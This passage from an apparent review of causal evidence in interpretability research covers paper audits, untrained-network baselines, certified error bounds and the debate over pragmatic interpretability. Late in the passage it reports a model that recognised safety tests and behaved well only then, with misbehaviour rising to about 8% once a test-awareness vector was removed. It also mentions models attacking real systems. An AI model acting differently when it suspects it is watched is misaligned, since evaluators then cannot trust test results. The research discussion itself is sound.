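| Does the paper have a section on identification assumptions? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Does it include a test that could refute the causal claim? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does a performance metric stand in for the assumptions? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

In the first row, "partly" means that the paper discusses some assumptions but has no section on them. Only the paper by Makelov and colleagues on dormant paths and one by Canby and colleagues on the reliability of probing separated metrics from assumptions. Both aimed to show how a good score can mislead.

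Lin and Liu picked the ten papers by hand and one person coded them, so the counts do not estimate how common the problem is, as they acknowledge. The answer to the first question also depends partly on layout, because a paper that explains its assumptions in the methods section gets no credit for a dedicated section, although its readers may learn just as much. Lin and Liu also criticise the 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues on GPT-2's name circuit for not addressing a concern that, by Lin and Liu's own account, Makelov and colleagues raised a year later.

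A larger audit of 30 papers is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the two coders worked only from each paper's title, abstract, year, venue and area of research. An abstract cannot show which sections a paper contains, yet Lin and Liu treat as their most robust finding that the coders recorded no section on identification assumptions in any of the papers. The number of papers that used a metric in place of assumptions was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders.

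The coders gave the same answer about disclosure for 57% of the papers. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. Lin and Liu argue that this low agreement supports their case, because coders would agree more if papers stated their assumptions clearly. It could equally mean that the coding rules were vague or that abstracts were the wrong place to look.

Lin and Liu borrow their remedy from econometrics, where authors are expected to say why their data can answer a causal question. They ask that a paper:

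1. say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or reports an association;
2. name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause;
3. list its assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, show how the results change without it, or say what finding would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

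The protocol does not require any particular theory of causation. Lin and Liu expect some authors to fill in such a section mechanically, and want reviewers to tell real assumptions from boilerplate. Their audit cannot show whether disclosure makes findings more reliable, because none of the audited papers followed the protocol.

How much a study must state and check should also depend on what it claims. "Writing this vector into layer 8 lowered the score by 2 on these prompts" is a causal statement that needs almost no identification assumptions, so a paper that claims only this could meet the protocol in a few lines. A paper that claims "Layer 8 stores the name" would have to state and check much more.

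### Comparing with untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues) separates several problems that researchers often group together as fragility. A result may change with the sample or the random seed. The best explanation of the kind a study allows may still fit the network badly. Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Or the study may not measure what it claims to measure, as when it tests whether a probe can read a concept but claims that the network uses that concept. More data help with the first problem but do little for the others.

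Their demonstration uses BERT, an early language model, with random weights. They ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and the sentences' sentiment. Several correlations passed the usual 5% significance threshold, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The correlations are easier to explain than the probe's success. With a 5% threshold, about 5 of every 100 unrelated quantities will pass by luck, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove them.

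A probe can beat chance even on a network with random weights, because the network still passes on information about the words it receives. The probe can learn, for example, that some patterns of activation go with words like "terrible". A claim about what a network has learned should therefore use the probe's accuracy on untrained copies as the baseline, rather than chance. Suppose a probe is right 85% of the time on a trained network and 75% of the time on untrained copies, where guessing would give 50%. The probe beats guessing by 35 points, but only 10 of those points could reflect training.

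Méloux and colleagues propose making this comparison a formal hypothesis test. Usually, the researcher runs the same analysis on the trained network and on many randomised copies, then counts how many copies score at least as high as the trained network. If none of 19 copies does, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. The analysis has to include every step that could inflate the score, such as choosing the best layer or training an alignment map. When Méloux and colleagues applied their test to probing, some findings disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller.

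A study can compare the trained network with one whose weights are fully random, but other comparisons suit different claims. Randomising a single block tests whether a result depends on what that block learned. Randomly rotating a layer's activations preserves everything a linear probe can read but changes which neurons carry it, so this comparison suits claims about individual neurons. A snapshot from partway through training can show whether the supposed mechanism appears before the ability it is meant to explain. This happened when flexible maps matched an algorithm to Pythia models that could not yet do the task.

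Méloux and colleagues call beating such baselines a low bar. An untrained network is a poor test of the parasite feature that tied verbs to the subject's gender, because that feature exploited grammar the trained network had learned and an untrained network has none. The comparison also doesn't help in choosing between two circuits in the trained network. For that, they recommend further interventions for which the remaining explanations predict different results. When many predictive models fit the same data, they recommend restricting the kinds of explanation allowed, for example by limiting the capacity of a probe.

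### Error bounds that survive repeated checking

A study that measures the right quantity still has to estimate it from a limited number of runs. Asiaee addresses this with Certified Interventional Fidelity. The researcher first declares a population of inputs D, a population of interventions Π and a score Y between 0 and 1. The estimand is the average score:

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with the input X drawn from D and the intervention I drawn from Π

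The score might measure whether a network and a simplified version of it give different outputs after the same swap, or how much of a behaviour a patch recovers.

The earlier figure of 738 runs for a margin of 5 points assumed that the researcher fixed the number in advance. In practice, people look at results as they arrive and are tempted to stop when the numbers look good, which makes false conclusions more likely. Asiaee's bound holds after every run at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

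|θ̂ₙ − θ| ≤ √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

Here θ̂ₙ is the average score over the first n runs, and δ is the accepted risk of error, such as 0.05. Each look at the data uses a part δₙ of that risk. The parts add to exactly δ, because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6. After 5,000 runs, the margin is 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for a study that planned 5,000 runs and looked only at the end. The wider margin allows a study to stop at any time without exceeding the accepted risk.

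Researchers also like to follow up failures by testing similar interventions, which would normally bias the average. Asiaee's solution is to draw from Π with probability 1 − α and from any distribution suggested by the earlier results with probability α. Each score then gets the weight

w = Π(I) / q(I)

where q is the resulting mixture. Suppose α is 0.3 and the researcher always uses that share to test one intervention that makes up 1% of Π. It now makes up 30.7% of the tests, and a weight of about 0.03 brings its influence back to 1%. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), or 1.43 here, and the margin above widens by the same factor.

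These margins are wide because they don't depend on how much the scores vary. To get narrower ones, the researcher can imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against a candidate value m for the average. After each run, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λ(Y − m), where λ is a bet chosen from earlier results. If m is the true average, the chance that the gambler ever reaches 1/δ units is at most δ. With δ at 0.05, the researcher discards every m against which the gambler has reached 20 units, and the remaining values form the interval.

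Asiaee tested both versions on a network that recognises handwritten digits. One simplified network kept the 256 units whose activations varied most, out of a layer of 512. Asiaee swapped the activations of some of these units between two images, in both the original and the simplified network, and recorded whether the two networks predicted the same digit. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the estimated agreement was 99.0%. The betting method certified agreement of at least 90% after 64 runs, while the simpler bound needed 1,141. At a 50% chance, estimated agreement fell to 68.9%, and none of the simplified networks reached the 90% threshold.

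The claim "this simplification is 99% faithful" is incomplete unless the study also states the population of interventions, Π. Choosing Π is a scientific decision, and more runs cannot correct a choice that does not fit the claim. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several populations, with interventions ranging from mild to severe.

A certificate also does not show that an explanation is the right one. In GPT-2's name task, circuits of three and 13 attention heads recovered an estimated 96.4% and 97.2% of the behaviour. Asiaee certified within 110 runs that both recover at least 90%. The certificates establish that restoring either set of heads recovers most of the behaviour on those prompts, but not which set the network relies on. A parasite feature with a high IIA could be certified in the same way. Asiaee states that the method solves estimation, not identification.

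A study that picks the best of many candidates needs a further correction. For a scan of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the simplest correction is to divide δ by 144. With 5,000 runs per head, this widens the margin only from 4.6 to 5.1 points, so the wider margin is a weak reason to skip the correction.

### Usefulness as the test

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tasks on current models that stand in for a goal it cannot yet test directly, such as keeping future systems safe. The team recommends trying simple methods first and adding complexity only when those fail.

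Nanda and colleagues' main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda and colleagues conclude that a very incomplete understanding of the model was enough to repair a broken test.

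They also draw on their own experience with autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 on the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and found it hard to say what a better score meant. They learned more from practical tasks. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on autoencoder units to generalize better to new kinds of data, but this mostly turned out to be false. The team then gave autoencoders a lower priority, though it still considers them useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

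Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of networks and now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning is less useful for catching problems. Another is a growing need to investigate incidents in which models behaved badly, including attacks on real computer systems.

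This change concerns which problems to work on and does not by itself justify weaker evidence. A monitor that reads activations to catch misbehaviour needs only an association that still holds when the model is in use. An investigation into why a model attacked a real system requires a stronger claim, because it has to determine whether the model would have acted differently if some internal state or part of the context had been different. That is a counterfactual about a single episode.

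Joshi and colleagues reply to the pragmatic view by arguing that success on a proxy task is weak evidence about conditions the task did not cover. To support a wider conclusion, a study must also rule out explanations that fit the proxy result but would fail on the real goal. In the review network, raising h₁ works perfectly for improving the scores of reviews about service, but if the second equation is the true one, it lowers the scores of reviews about food. Joshi and colleagues cite similar failures in practice, such as edits to a model's knowledge that disappear when someone rephrases the question.

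The same concern applies to the 8% figure, which measures what the model did in those tests after the researchers subtracted that vector. Reading it as the rate at which the model misbehaves when it does not suspect a test assumes that the subtraction changed the model's awareness and nothing else that affects its conduct. Nanda and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work. They also warn that people can optimise for a proxy until it stops tracking the goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss strategic deception.

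Joshi and colleagues argue that a theory of identifiability would make failures on new data predictable. Their example is the failure of autoencoder classifiers, but testing on a practical task had already exposed that problem in the study they cite, which Nanda, Engels and a third member of the DeepMind team co-wrote. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has not yet been shown to predict failures in advance, so for now the pragmatic approach has the better record of finding them.

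The two positions differ less on individual experiments than on research strategy. Nanda and colleagues count a causal prediction as a proxy task. Their example is the claim that refusal depends on a single direction, which implies that removing the direction will make a model comply with harmful requests. That prediction already specifies an intervention and an outcome, and one more sentence could give the range of prompts. Proving that no other explanation fits takes much more work, and is worth doing mainly when the remaining explanations lead to different predictions for conditions in which someone will rely on the result. Often a well-chosen test is enough. In the review network, copying h₁ into one review about food would distinguish between the two equations.
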